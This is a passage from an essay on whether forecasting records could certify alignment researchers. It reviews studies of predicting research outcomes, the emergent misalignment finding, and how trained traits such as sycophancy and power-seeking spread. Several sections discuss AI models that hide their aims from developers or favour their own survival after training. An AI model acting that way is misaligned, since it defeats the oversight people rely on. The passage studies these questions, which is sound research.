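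The academics' average forecast missed the true scores by 94 points, or about 5%, and correlated with them at 0.77. A typical individual missed by 169 points, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

None of the usual credentials showed which individuals to trust. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students were as accurate as faculty. The least-cited third of the academics did best. Behavioural economists had no clear advantage over other economists or psychologists. An academic who had published on the topic of a particular group, such as charitable giving, forecast that group no better than the others, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 5% of the typical error. The half of the academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research were no more accurate than the rest.

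The academics expected the 15 most-cited among them to forecast better than the rest and PhD students to forecast worse, and they were wrong about both. An outsider who asks alignment researchers which of their colleagues forecast well may get answers that are just as confident and mistaken.

DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, business students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers missed by 272 points on average, far more than the academics. But they ranked the experimental groups about as well as the academics, and the workers' combined ranking was better, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.83. Their errors were mostly in the general level of the scores, which a quarter of them underestimated by at least 200 points.

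DellaVigna and Pope then tried to identify the best non-experts in advance, mainly from each person's error on one trial question, about the group paid 4 cents per 100 points, but also from their confidence and how long they took on the survey. The best fifth of the Mechanical Turk workers and the best fifth of the students, chosen this way, each had a combined error of 73 points on the other questions, against 95 for the academics. Selecting people mainly on one scored forecast therefore identified more accurate forecasters, which selecting on degrees, rank and citations had not done.

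This is the most encouraging result there is for a prediction credential, though the trial question measured something fairly narrow. Forecasters could estimate the 4-cent result by interpolating between the 1-cent and 10-cent results, which they had all seen. People who did this sensibly also tended to have the general level right, which improved all their other forecasts. They were only slightly better at ranking the incentives, which someone choosing an adviser on how to motivate workers would care about. An error 100 points smaller on the trial question went with a rise of 0.02 in rank correlation, from a typical 0.4.

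Selection also failed among the academics. The fifth with the best predicted accuracy did no better than the whole group, because academics differed less from one another in skill than non-experts did. The error on one question correlated with the error on another at 0.29 for non-experts and 0.09 for academics. Alignment researchers may resemble the academics, with similar training and similar guesses. If so, a short record could separate good outsiders from bad ones but would not be enough to rank the researchers. A longer record might still rank them. If the correlation were 0.09 between any two questions, academics' average errors over 15 questions would correlate at roughly 0.6 with their average errors over another 15.

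### Choosing between research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave AI researchers pairs of ideas from their own field and asked which idea in each pair had worked better. Both ideas had the same goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its rules. The answers came from published papers that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks.

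Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language technology, five for each of five topics, including alignment. The researchers averaged about 19 papers each, and two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of a topic's five researchers was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what tossing a coin would give.

The researchers' agreement with one another was also close to chance. Each researcher sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

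Wen and colleagues then picked the researcher who scored best on each topic, and this group got 60% on those same questions. Luck alone would produce a higher score. If five people answer nine questions by tossing coins, the best of them gets about 69% right on average. The researchers' answers weren't independent coin tosses, so the comparison is rough, but these scores don't show that any of the 25 could do the task, and a credential based on them would have certified five people for being lucky.

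Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the researchers' vote. Random guessing would sometimes do as well on so few pairs, but the model also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 newer pairs, too high a score to be luck. No humans attempted the full set. On a separate set of unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have found online, the model scored 63.6%.

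The model's accuracy is weak evidence that it could explain its answers. The version that scored 77% learned from results alone and gave only a verdict. When Wen and colleagues trained versions to write out their reasoning first, accuracy fell to about 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was poor because the model had started out near chance. The best forecaster in the study had seen thousands of past results and offered no reasons, and a prediction record would have ranked it above every researcher who gave reasons.

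The questions were probably harder than the choices a working researcher usually faces, because published comparisons include only ideas that somebody thought worth building, which excludes most of the plainly bad ones. Researchers may be much better at spotting hopeless ideas than at choosing between two plausible ones.

### Who expected emergent misalignment

Questions about how training changes a model's behaviour are closer to the ones alignment advisers need to answer. The best-known test of whether people can predict such changes is the survey that Evans and colleagues ran before publishing the emergent misalignment result in early 2025.

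Betley, Tan and colleagues write in *Emergent Misalignment* that they found the result by coincidence. They had trained models on insecure code for a different project, on whether models can describe their own habits. When they asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the answer was no, so they checked whether this was true. Noticing an odd answer and following it up is a valuable research skill that a record of forecasts would not credit.

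The team surveyed AI safety researchers who hadn't seen the results, asking how surprising they would find each outcome on a long list of possible experimental outcomes. The list mixed the real outcomes with other plausible ones, so respondents couldn't tell which had happened. According to Evans's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*, respondents found the real results highly surprising, above all the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

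Hiding the true result in a list was a good design, because a researcher asked only about insecure code would have guessed that something odd had happened. But the survey was small, and it asked for degrees of surprise, which can't be turned into a Brier score. It shows that the researchers as a group didn't expect the result, but not which of them came closest to predicting it, which a credential would have to measure.

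A forecast of the headline result would also have been hard to settle. The 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) contrasts this with the rate of about 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. If a researcher had given a 70% chance that more than a tenth of the answers would be misaligned, their Brier score would be 0.09 on the first set and 0.49 on the second.

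A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that the smaller figure was barely a result, since a version of GPT-4o trained to accept harmful requests gave misaligned answers at almost the same rate. The follow-up work in that post partly answers this objection. Ordinary chat models trained on bad medical advice, reckless sports tips and risky financial advice gave misaligned answers to general questions between 18% and 39% of the time. The commenter replied that medical advice is much more like relationship advice than code is, so the effect was less broad than it looked. A forecast would have to define "broad" in advance.

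### Claims made after the result

When the paper came out, many people said they had expected the result. One told Evans that a model deliberately trained to harm its users in one area would naturally become harmful in others. Evans replied by pointing to the survey. The pseudonymous writer Janus asked why those who found the result obvious had never mentioned it beforehand, and observed that far more people call results obvious afterwards than predict them.

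Some people were more candid. Colin Fraser, a commentator on language models, claimed that he had predicted the result but was still surprised by it. According to thezvi, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which was right but deserves little credit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome".

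The referees at *Nature*, which published the paper, also disagreed, as the *Peer Review File* shows. One called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another described the observation as novel in a first report, but argued in the second that it was unsurprising, because a 2024 paper had already shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. On this view, narrow training had switched refusal off. But the models trained on insecure code behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests, and they expressed malice that nobody had asked for. Few readers of the 2024 paper would have inferred from it that a model trained to write insecure code would admire dictators.

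The most popular explanation today is that a language model has learned many characters from its training text, and that further training makes some of them more prominent. Code with hidden security holes looks like the work of somebody malicious, so training on it makes the malicious characters more prominent. This explanation is reasonable, but it could also have accounted for the model staying friendly. Most insecure code on the internet comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the same reasoning could have led us to expect careless characters instead.

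Defenders of the theory can reply that it only requires malice to become more common than it was before training, and that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful. They may well be right. The argument is about what the theory implied before anyone knew the result, which is very hard to settle from memory, but a probability written down beforehand would have settled it.

A dated forecast also has to be specific to earn much credit. Some alignment researchers have long held that training will generalise in strange ways that nobody can foresee. Suppose one of them had given a 95% chance that narrow training would have some strange side effect, and a sceptic had given 80%. By the ratio Goldman uses, the result would favour the researcher by only 1.2 to 1. If the researcher had instead given a 20% chance that a model trained on insecure code would praise dictators, and everyone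 else had said 1%, the result would favour the researcher by 20 to 1. The Brier score for the 20% forecast would be 0.64, which is poor on its own but better than the others' 0.98.

A few people made checkable forecasts after the first result came out. Fraser suggested that training on insecure code might be reversing what OpenAI had taught GPT-4o about good behaviour. If so, the misalignment should not appear in a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not yet trained in how to behave. *On Emergent Misalignment* put the question to Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in a base model too. Betley and colleagues, who had reported the first result, later ran the experiment and found that it did. Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the prompt cast them as an assistant, compared with about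 3% for those trained on secure code.

That result counts against Fraser's explanation and in favour of Claude's forecast, though it is only one forecast. Organisers should look for questions like this one, where two explanations imply different answers and an experiment can decide between them. People with opposite theories would give the same answer to most questions about training, for example that bad data makes models worse.

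### What predicts the side effects of training

A study published in November 2026 also found that both safety researchers and AI models were poor at predicting the results of safety experiments.

Some methods do predict how training will change a model, mostly by running a smaller experiment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues compared several of them in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026). They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and willingness to take risks. For each trait, they trained a model on 50 answers that displayed it, then measured how much the other 23 traits had changed. They did this with three open models, one of them a base model. After dropping the runs in which training had failed to instil the trait, they had about 1,400 side effects to predict.

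They scored each method by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the side effects with the real one. A score of 1 means the order is exactly right, and 0 means the method does no better than a random order.

| Method of forecasting the side effects | Rank correlation | New training needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same training on the other two models | 0.71 | Yes |
| Instruct the untrained model to display the trait, and see what else changes | 0.58 | No |
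| Average the side effects of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 | Yes, many runs |
| Train the model on examples of nothing in particular | 0.34 | Yes |
| Ask Claude Opus 5.5 to reason it out | 0.21 to 0.35 | No |
| Ask the model itself what would happen | 0.24 | No |
| Assume that if trait B changes trait A, then A changes B equally | 0.18 | Yes |

The same training on other models performed much better. The second method is the most useful in practice because it takes a few minutes and needs no training. The researcher writes an instruction such as "always agree with the user" and watches what else the model starts doing.

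Claude's score matters most for a credential based on understanding, because Claude had to work from descriptions. Hunter and colleagues gave it the definitions of the traits and the test questions, and in most conditions one of eight written theories of how models generalise. Two conditions supplied no theory, and one of those invited Claude to trust its intuition. None of the theories clearly raised Claude's score above its scores without one.

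The comparison is somewhat uneven because the other methods could look at experiments, while Claude could not and had to give one forecast for all three models. Claude also isn't an alignment researcher with years of practice, and nobody has measured how well such researchers score on these questions. Still, Claude is a capable reasoner, and using eight of the field's current ideas about generalisation did not measurably improve its forecasts over a hunch.

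Anyone relying on common sense would have predicted several of the side effects wrongly. Training on cooperation made all three models more likely to help with harmful requests and, on average, made them less agreeable and more punitive. Cooperative people tend to be kinder, and a forecast based on human personality research got the direction wrong. Among the apparently harmless traits, the largest side effect came from training models to claim that they were sentient, which made them favour their own survival much more strongly.

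The averaging method ignores which trait the training was about, yet it does as well as the instruction test, because each model changes in its own characteristic way whatever it learns. Almost any training made Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, one of the three models, more likely to call itself sentient, less likely to refuse harmful requests and less caring towards users. A forecaster who had noticed this could predict fewer refusals after every new training run on that model and build a respectable record without reading the training data.

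### A line that several models share

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found an even simpler rule in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026). They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave such advice on that subject and on others, such as home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, so some models learned the bad behaviour thoroughly and others barely learned it.

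They then converted each rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With rates on this scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject)

The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on repairs about 16% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the repair rate would rise to about 36%.

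Models of different sizes and from different companies lay near the same line, so a researcher can fit it on some models and use it to predict another's results. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time. The prediction explained a median of 94% of the variation in the missing model's results for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. The researcher still has to measure the trained model's rate on the training subject before making a prediction, but that is easier than testing the model on every other subject.

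The rule also fails in some cases. One model, OLMo-3-7B, spread unsafe behaviour from extreme sports to medicine far less than the other four did. The more important failure came when the team trained only some of the layers through which a language model processes text. Ordinary training adjusts all of them. When the team adjusted only the last three, the model still learned to give bad medical advice but carried less of it over to other subjects. For medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.37, against 0.63 when they adjusted only the first three. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. Nobody can yet fully explain why the line exists or why the choice of layers matters for unsafe advice but not for sycophancy.

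### Whether a cheap test counts as expertise

A candidate for the credential could already answer one of Chen and colleagues' questions by training two small open models on the same data, seeing whether the failure appears, checking what an instruction does to the target model, and writing down a probability. This would require some computing time but no opinion about why models generalise. A candidate who worked this way might well have the best record in the field.

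Hubinger made this objection in 2023, before anyone had such figures. Hunter and colleagues have now found that, of the methods they compared, training similar models was the best and reasoning from theories was near the bottom. On the available evidence, then, a high score on questions about training mainly suggests that the researcher ran the right small experiments.

The opposing view is that knowing which small experiment to run is a large part of expertise. Aeronautical engineers test small models of aircraft in wind tunnels, and nobody calls that cheating. Their expertise lies in knowing which results carry over to the full-sized aircraft.

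The October and November studies support this view, because the quick tests fail in ways that a novice wouldn't foresee. Showing a model a few examples of a trait in the prompt predicted the side effects of training with a correlation of 0.67 in the base model, but only 0.16 in the chat version. The assumption that side effects run equally in both directions scored 0.18 for training on examples and 0.56 for reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for displaying the trait. Mukherjee and colleagues' line holds when the length of training or the amount of data changes, but shifts when only the last layers learn. Someone who knew beforehand when to trust each of these tests would be worth asking for advice.

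However, a candidate can know these things either from reading the results or from having an idea of why the tests work and where they'll stop working. Reading the results takes an afternoon, but that knowledge is only reliable while models and training methods stay roughly the same. An idea of why the tests work seems within reach for drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift points back towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits, which suggests that almost any new training wears away some of the manners the developer added last. Anyone who believed this could predict the drift by comparing the base model with the developer's finished version, without training anything. They could also guess that the drift would be weaker in a model whose manners were more deeply ingrained, which nobody has tested.

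Both kinds of knowledge lead to the same answers on familiar questions, so an organiser has to choose unfamiliar ones. One approach is to forbid experiments, as Chan's proposal does. This would stop candidates from relying on quick tests, but it would also examine them on something they never do at work. A candidate who knew about drift or the base rate could also still do well without much understanding.

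A better approach is to let candidates run whatever they like and use the small-model test as the baseline. The researcher discussed earlier had a Brier score of 0.139, against 0.172 for the base rate. If a mechanical forecast from two small models also scored 0.139, the researcher would have shown no skill beyond what anyone could get by running those models. A candidate who scored 0.125 on the same questions would know something that couldn't be learned from the small models. That margin is small, and by the earlier arithmetic it would take hundreds of questions to be sure of it.

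Organisers could shorten this by asking candidates to say, before the experiment, where the small-model test will be wrong. The candidate will agree with the test on most questions, and organisers learn nothing about the candidate from those. The informative questions are those where the small models become deceptive and the candidate predicts, with a reason, that the large one won't. Late-layer training would have made a good question of this kind in October 2026, but by the end of November anyone could read the answer. Organisers would therefore need a steady supply of training methods that nobody had yet tried.

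## From near-term accuracy to questions that cannot yet be checked

Suppose an organiser does keep finding untried training methods, and after several years one researcher has an excellent record of predicting their effects. A government then asks her whether a model far more capable than today's would hide its aims from its developers. Nobody can check her answer yet, so the government has to decide how much her record should count.

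### When a result separates two theories

Goldman's novice used a ratio of probabilities to judge how much an expert's belief was worth. The same ratio works for comparing two theories, A and B. After a result, the odds on A over B are

odds before × P(result, if A is true) / P(result, if B is true)

A result that was 90% likely under hypothesis A and 45% likely under hypothesis B doubles the odds of A relative to B, but one that was 90% likely under both leaves the odds unchanged, however hard it was to predict.

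Suppose one researcher thinks today's training methods will keep working as models become more capable, while another thinks they will work only until a model is capable enough to gain by deceiving its developers. Both can run the same small experiments before next month's training run and forecast the same probability. After a thousand such forecasts, both may have excellent records, but those records will provide no evidence about which theory is right. Testing the theories against each other requires a question for which they imply different probabilities and which resolves soon enough to be useful.

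### The Olympiad bet

The alignment thinkers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky once looked for such a question. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, expects AI to become powerful fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. In late 2021 they argued about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

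In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their models had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked within the human contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. A public prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

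The ratio of their probabilities is 16/8, so the result doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky's view 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, about 1.1, and the same person would have raised Christiano's view only from 50% to 52%. Christiano called the first outcome one "bit" of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds, and the second an eighth of a bit.

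Christiano originally wrote that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if Yudkowsky won the bet. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, which would raise the probability assigned to Yudkowsky's view from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely conceded and moved the advice to a footnote. Each man had spent at most a few hours on the question, so the bet compared two quick guesses, and the theories behind them might have justified other numbers.

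A market that a reader set up after the post also did better than Yudkowsky on this question. It traded at 58% until one commenter bet it down to 40%. By the same arithmetic, even the lower price beats Yudkowsky's forecast by 2.5 to 1 and Christiano's by 5 to 1. Few people would conclude that the market's traders understand artificial minds better than either of them.

The result was also unusually informative, because something happened that both men thought unlikely. If Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, the average gain from such a question is

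0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.92)

or about 0.05 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 take 4.3 bits, so the two would have needed about 87 independent questions of this kind to expect them.

### From the speed of progress to alignment

Christiano also wrote down beforehand what he would conclude if he lost. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on an enormous scale) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, from 30% to about 50%. He expected to learn little about the deeper facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people already work, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

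Neither man listed alignment among the things the bet would test. It has an indirect connection, since a sudden takeoff would leave developers less time to find and correct faults. Suppose someone thinks alignment has a 60% chance of failing if Yudkowsky is right about speed and a 40% chance if Christiano is. Before the Olympiad, with even odds on the two, this person would put failure at 50%. Afterwards the figure is

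0.67 × 60% + 0.33 × 40% ≈ 53%

One bit of evidence about speed shifts the estimate about alignment by only three percentage points, and even that depends on the 60% and 40% figures, which the Olympiad did not test.

The evidence about speed may be weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had anticipated that an AI with four contests in which to try would need only one easy paper. He was therefore more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance of success. Neither company's model solved the hardest problem of 2025. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that claim, so nobody can calculate how much credit Christiano should get.

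Both men had wanted more bets. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but they struggled to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the end of the world. Christiano also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that its happening would count against Yudkowsky, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

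### Whether a mixed record should limit deference

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give this estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He based this on six examples from Yudkowsky's record.

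In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2010 and thought it would probably lead to human extinction. In 2001 he thought that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel considers both predictions clear misses. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a small team in a basement, with little computing power, makes a few deep discoveries and builds an AI that quickly transforms the world. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

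The other three examples are more open to dispute. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive even though they had large gaps, relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave, and has never publicly reckoned with his failed predictions.

Garfinkel told readers that he had picked bad examples on purpose and that a complete survey would look better. Critics still objected to the post. Several examples were more than fifteen years old, Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his earliest opinions, and the date in the 2001 document was explicitly only a guess. A determined critic could produce such a list about anyone prominent, since someone who made fifty bold predictions and got forty right would still have ten failures to write about. Because a critic could find six failures for a good forecaster or a bad one, the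 list by itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The content of the examples does matter to some extent. On nanotechnology, Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had once before, after years of thought, been extremely confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and had founded an organisation partly because of it. Two such misses are reason enough to doubt a probability near 100%, but they don't show that other researchers deserve equal trust, because Garfinkel hadn't examined anyone else's record.

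Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made a different objection in the comments on the post. Yudkowsky was among the first to work out why AI might be dangerous, and Ngo thinks that people who develop new ideas will always have mixed records. In his view, many people with clean records never made a large claim. Some also defer to others when they report their beliefs, which makes them look well calibrated but gives outsiders nothing new. Garfinkel answered that originality and reliable probabilities are separate qualities, and that he was writing only about the second.

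Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained why the probabilities matter to funders. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work on preventing extinction by pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is under 50%, that work matters in more than half of futures. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook a share of the resources, because few people have an outlook coherent enough to act on.

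Ngo and Shah rated how well various signs predict that following someone's advice will turn out well. Shah gave a person's stated beliefs 3 out of 10, and Ngo gave calibrated probabilities 2. Shah gave 7 to the likely effects of the policies the person had recommended in the past, but rated how easy those effects are to judge at only 1 out of 10. These ratings are guesses from a comment thread, but Ngo and Shah disagreed about nearly everything else there, and both thought that accurate beliefs were only a modest sign of good advice.

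A scoring scheme could partly answer Ngo's objection by comparing people's probabilities on the same questions instead of counting misses. Someone who gives 16% to an event that others give 8% will usually be wrong in the everyday sense, but will score better than the others if the event happens. The Olympiad result came three years after Garfinkel's post and is evidence in the other direction.

### Theories that expect AI to look fine until it fails

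Many pessimists about alignment expect AI to behave well until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly. Critics object that this theory is compatible with anything that happens beforehand, and that some of its credibility should shift to a theory that predicts the present more precisely.

In one long online argument, a pessimist said that the two sides would probably make the same short-term predictions, so neither would gain credit from the results. A critic disagreed and listed implications of the pessimists' ideas that had turned out false. If complex human goals are very hard to convey to a machine, developers should have struggled to make OpenAI's GPT-4 helpful. If an AI has great difficulty reasoning about its own future behaviour, Constitutional AI should have gone badly. In that method, a model checks possible training examples against written principles, and its developers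 train it on the ones that pass. Both efforts went well. The critic also recalled telling the pessimist in person that researchers could steer a model by adding a signal to its internal activity. The pessimist had disagreed, but experiments showed that this works.

Another participant argued that someone with a theory of good moves in Go shouldn't lose credit for a poor guess about chess, and that the pessimists' theory was only ever about systems much more capable than today's.

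The two sides disagree about the probabilities each would have given the good results in advance. If the critic would have given ten independent good results 95% each and the pessimist 60%, the likelihood ratio favors the critic by 1.58 for each result and about 100 to 1 for all ten. If the pessimist would also have said 95%, the ratio is 1 to 1. Nobody can now know what the pessimists would have said, though the steering example suggests that at least one of them would have got some of today's results wrong.

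Even a ratio of 100 to 1 might not bear on the question that matters. The critic holds that training works well today for certain reasons, and that those reasons will also apply to much stronger systems. Evidence from present models can make the first claim nearly certain, but a rival who accepts that claim and denies the second gets exactly the same credit from every result so far. This may also partly explain why near-term accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were almost unrelated in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

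Pessimists could help by saying when they expect the failure. When another participant asked one of them at what level of ability training on human feedback would stop working, the pessimist said it would be in systems that act very independently and understand their own situation well, but wouldn't be more exact. Suppose a pessimist gave each new generation of models a 20% chance of failing badly, and an optimist gave 2%. Five generations without a failure would favour the optimist by (0.98/0.8)⁵, or about 2.8 to 1. A failure in the first generation would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1. Outsiders would learn something from each generation, but more from a failure than from a success.

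### Forecasts scored decades later

There is little evidence about whether forecasting skill extends to distant events. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most arguments on the subject rest on anecdotes, since a proper experiment takes at least ten years. Philip Tetlock was able to use forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, when he asked specialists and other highly educated people about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

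In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers and whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The border questions date only from 1997.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. The table shows some of the average 25-year forecasts from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues.

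| Country | Specialists | Others | Openly nuclear by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Given one country that acquired nuclear weapons and one that didn't, specialists' 25-year forecasts rated the first as more likely to do so 97% of the time, compared with 89% for non-specialists. The specialists' lead was larger at 25 years than at five. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists, and both groups' accuracy fell faster with longer time horizons than it did on the nuclear questions.

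Political scientists who commented on the study suggested why. Daniel Treisman proposed that expertise helps when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody knows them. A country needs certain materials, skills and a motive to build a bomb, whereas borders change for all sorts of local reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed outsider to miss key points. Etel Solingen thought the generalists had overestimated the risk from countries such as Taiwan and Saudi Arabia because they relied on one broad theory, that threatened states want their own bomb.

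The evidence is slight. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988, including four specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists on nuclear weapons. They spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with no options between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. On nuclear weapons, all the "yes" answers came from three countries. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that the result may be a fluke.

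The study also didn't test prediction records as a credential. Tetlock counted people as specialists because of their careers and publications, so if anything the nuclear result supports ordinary credentials. The study does lend some support to prediction records, because people who were more accurate at five years were still more accurate at 25, but the question was the same and only the date had changed. In alignment the systems will change too, and outsiders want to know whether the regularities researchers have found in today's models will hold in much more capable ones.

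The forecasters' views on nuclear war are closer to the alignment case. Specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the specialists gave 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100, and the others gave 30% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues had hoped to use the better forecasters' record to refine the long-range estimate, but could not because the two groups' estimates were nearly the same.

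They also calculated what the Brier scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Experts who give a catastrophe a low probability will have the better record until one happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, but that penalty would still come only after the disaster.

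One property of a long-range forecast can be checked immediately, which is whether it is consistent. If the risk in each five-year period is f, and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A researcher who gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years should give about 23% for 25 years, or explain why the risk will fall. In Tetlock's data, the nuclear specialists came closest to this constant-risk formula. Organisers could use it to catch careless candidates, though a consistent forecast can still start from a wrong five-year estimate.

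### Scoring people on what others think

Because the outcomes are so far away, some researchers would instead score forecasters against other people's judgements, a method called intersubjective scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a version called Reciprocal Scoring. Organisers randomly assign proven forecasters to separate teams. Each team predicts the other's median answer, for example on the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, and finds out within days how close it came.

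Forecasters could collude, or all agree to say 50% to save effort, so the organisers need rules that make this impractical. Karger and colleagues argue that if those rules work, a forecaster's best strategy is to study the question and report what thoughtful people would conclude, which should be her own best guess at the truth. They would also ask for an ordinary forecast on every such question, so the two can be compared once the answer is known. In the short run the two kinds of score agree closely. Karger and colleagues call the new score a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it also helps predict real outcomes.

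Scoring researchers on how well they predict another team's forecast works as long as that team is roughly right. Suppose a researcher believes that a certain training method has a 40% chance of producing a deceptive model, and expects the other team to say 3%. If she says 40% and the other team does say 3%, her squared error is 0.137. If she says 3%, it is zero. The scheme therefore rewards her for hiding the opinion that outsiders most need to hear. If she reports 40% and is correct, she will still rank below researchers who wrongly said 3%.

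Someone scored on predicting expert opinion can do well by repeating the experts' mistakes. A nineteenth-century physicist would have earned full marks for predicting that other physicists believed in the aether. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by nearly thirty years about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and a person scored on predicting the survey would have done perfectly by making the same error. The safety researchers surveyed before the emergent misalignment result was published were surprised by it, so anyone who had predicted their opinions well would have been surprised too.

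A good intersubjective score therefore certifies roughly what a doctorate does, that its holder knows what the field thinks.

A related idea is to have junior people predict a senior researcher's conclusions. In one experiment, forecasters predicted how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a respected generalist researcher, would judge claims about the industrial revolution, such as that Britain's laws were friendlier to industry than those of continental Europe. She then investigated a random sample of the claims. Since forecasters didn't know which claims would be sampled, they had to take all of them seriously. A senior researcher with little time could in principle score hundreds of people this way.

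Forecasters recruited from communities interested in forecasting predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well, scoring about the same as someone who gives 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens. Paid online workers did about as badly as someone who gives such an event 5%. But a dollar spent on the first group bought only about 73% as much as a dollar spent on Van Nostrand's own time. She had also read some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions, so some forecasters may have influenced the answer they were predicting.

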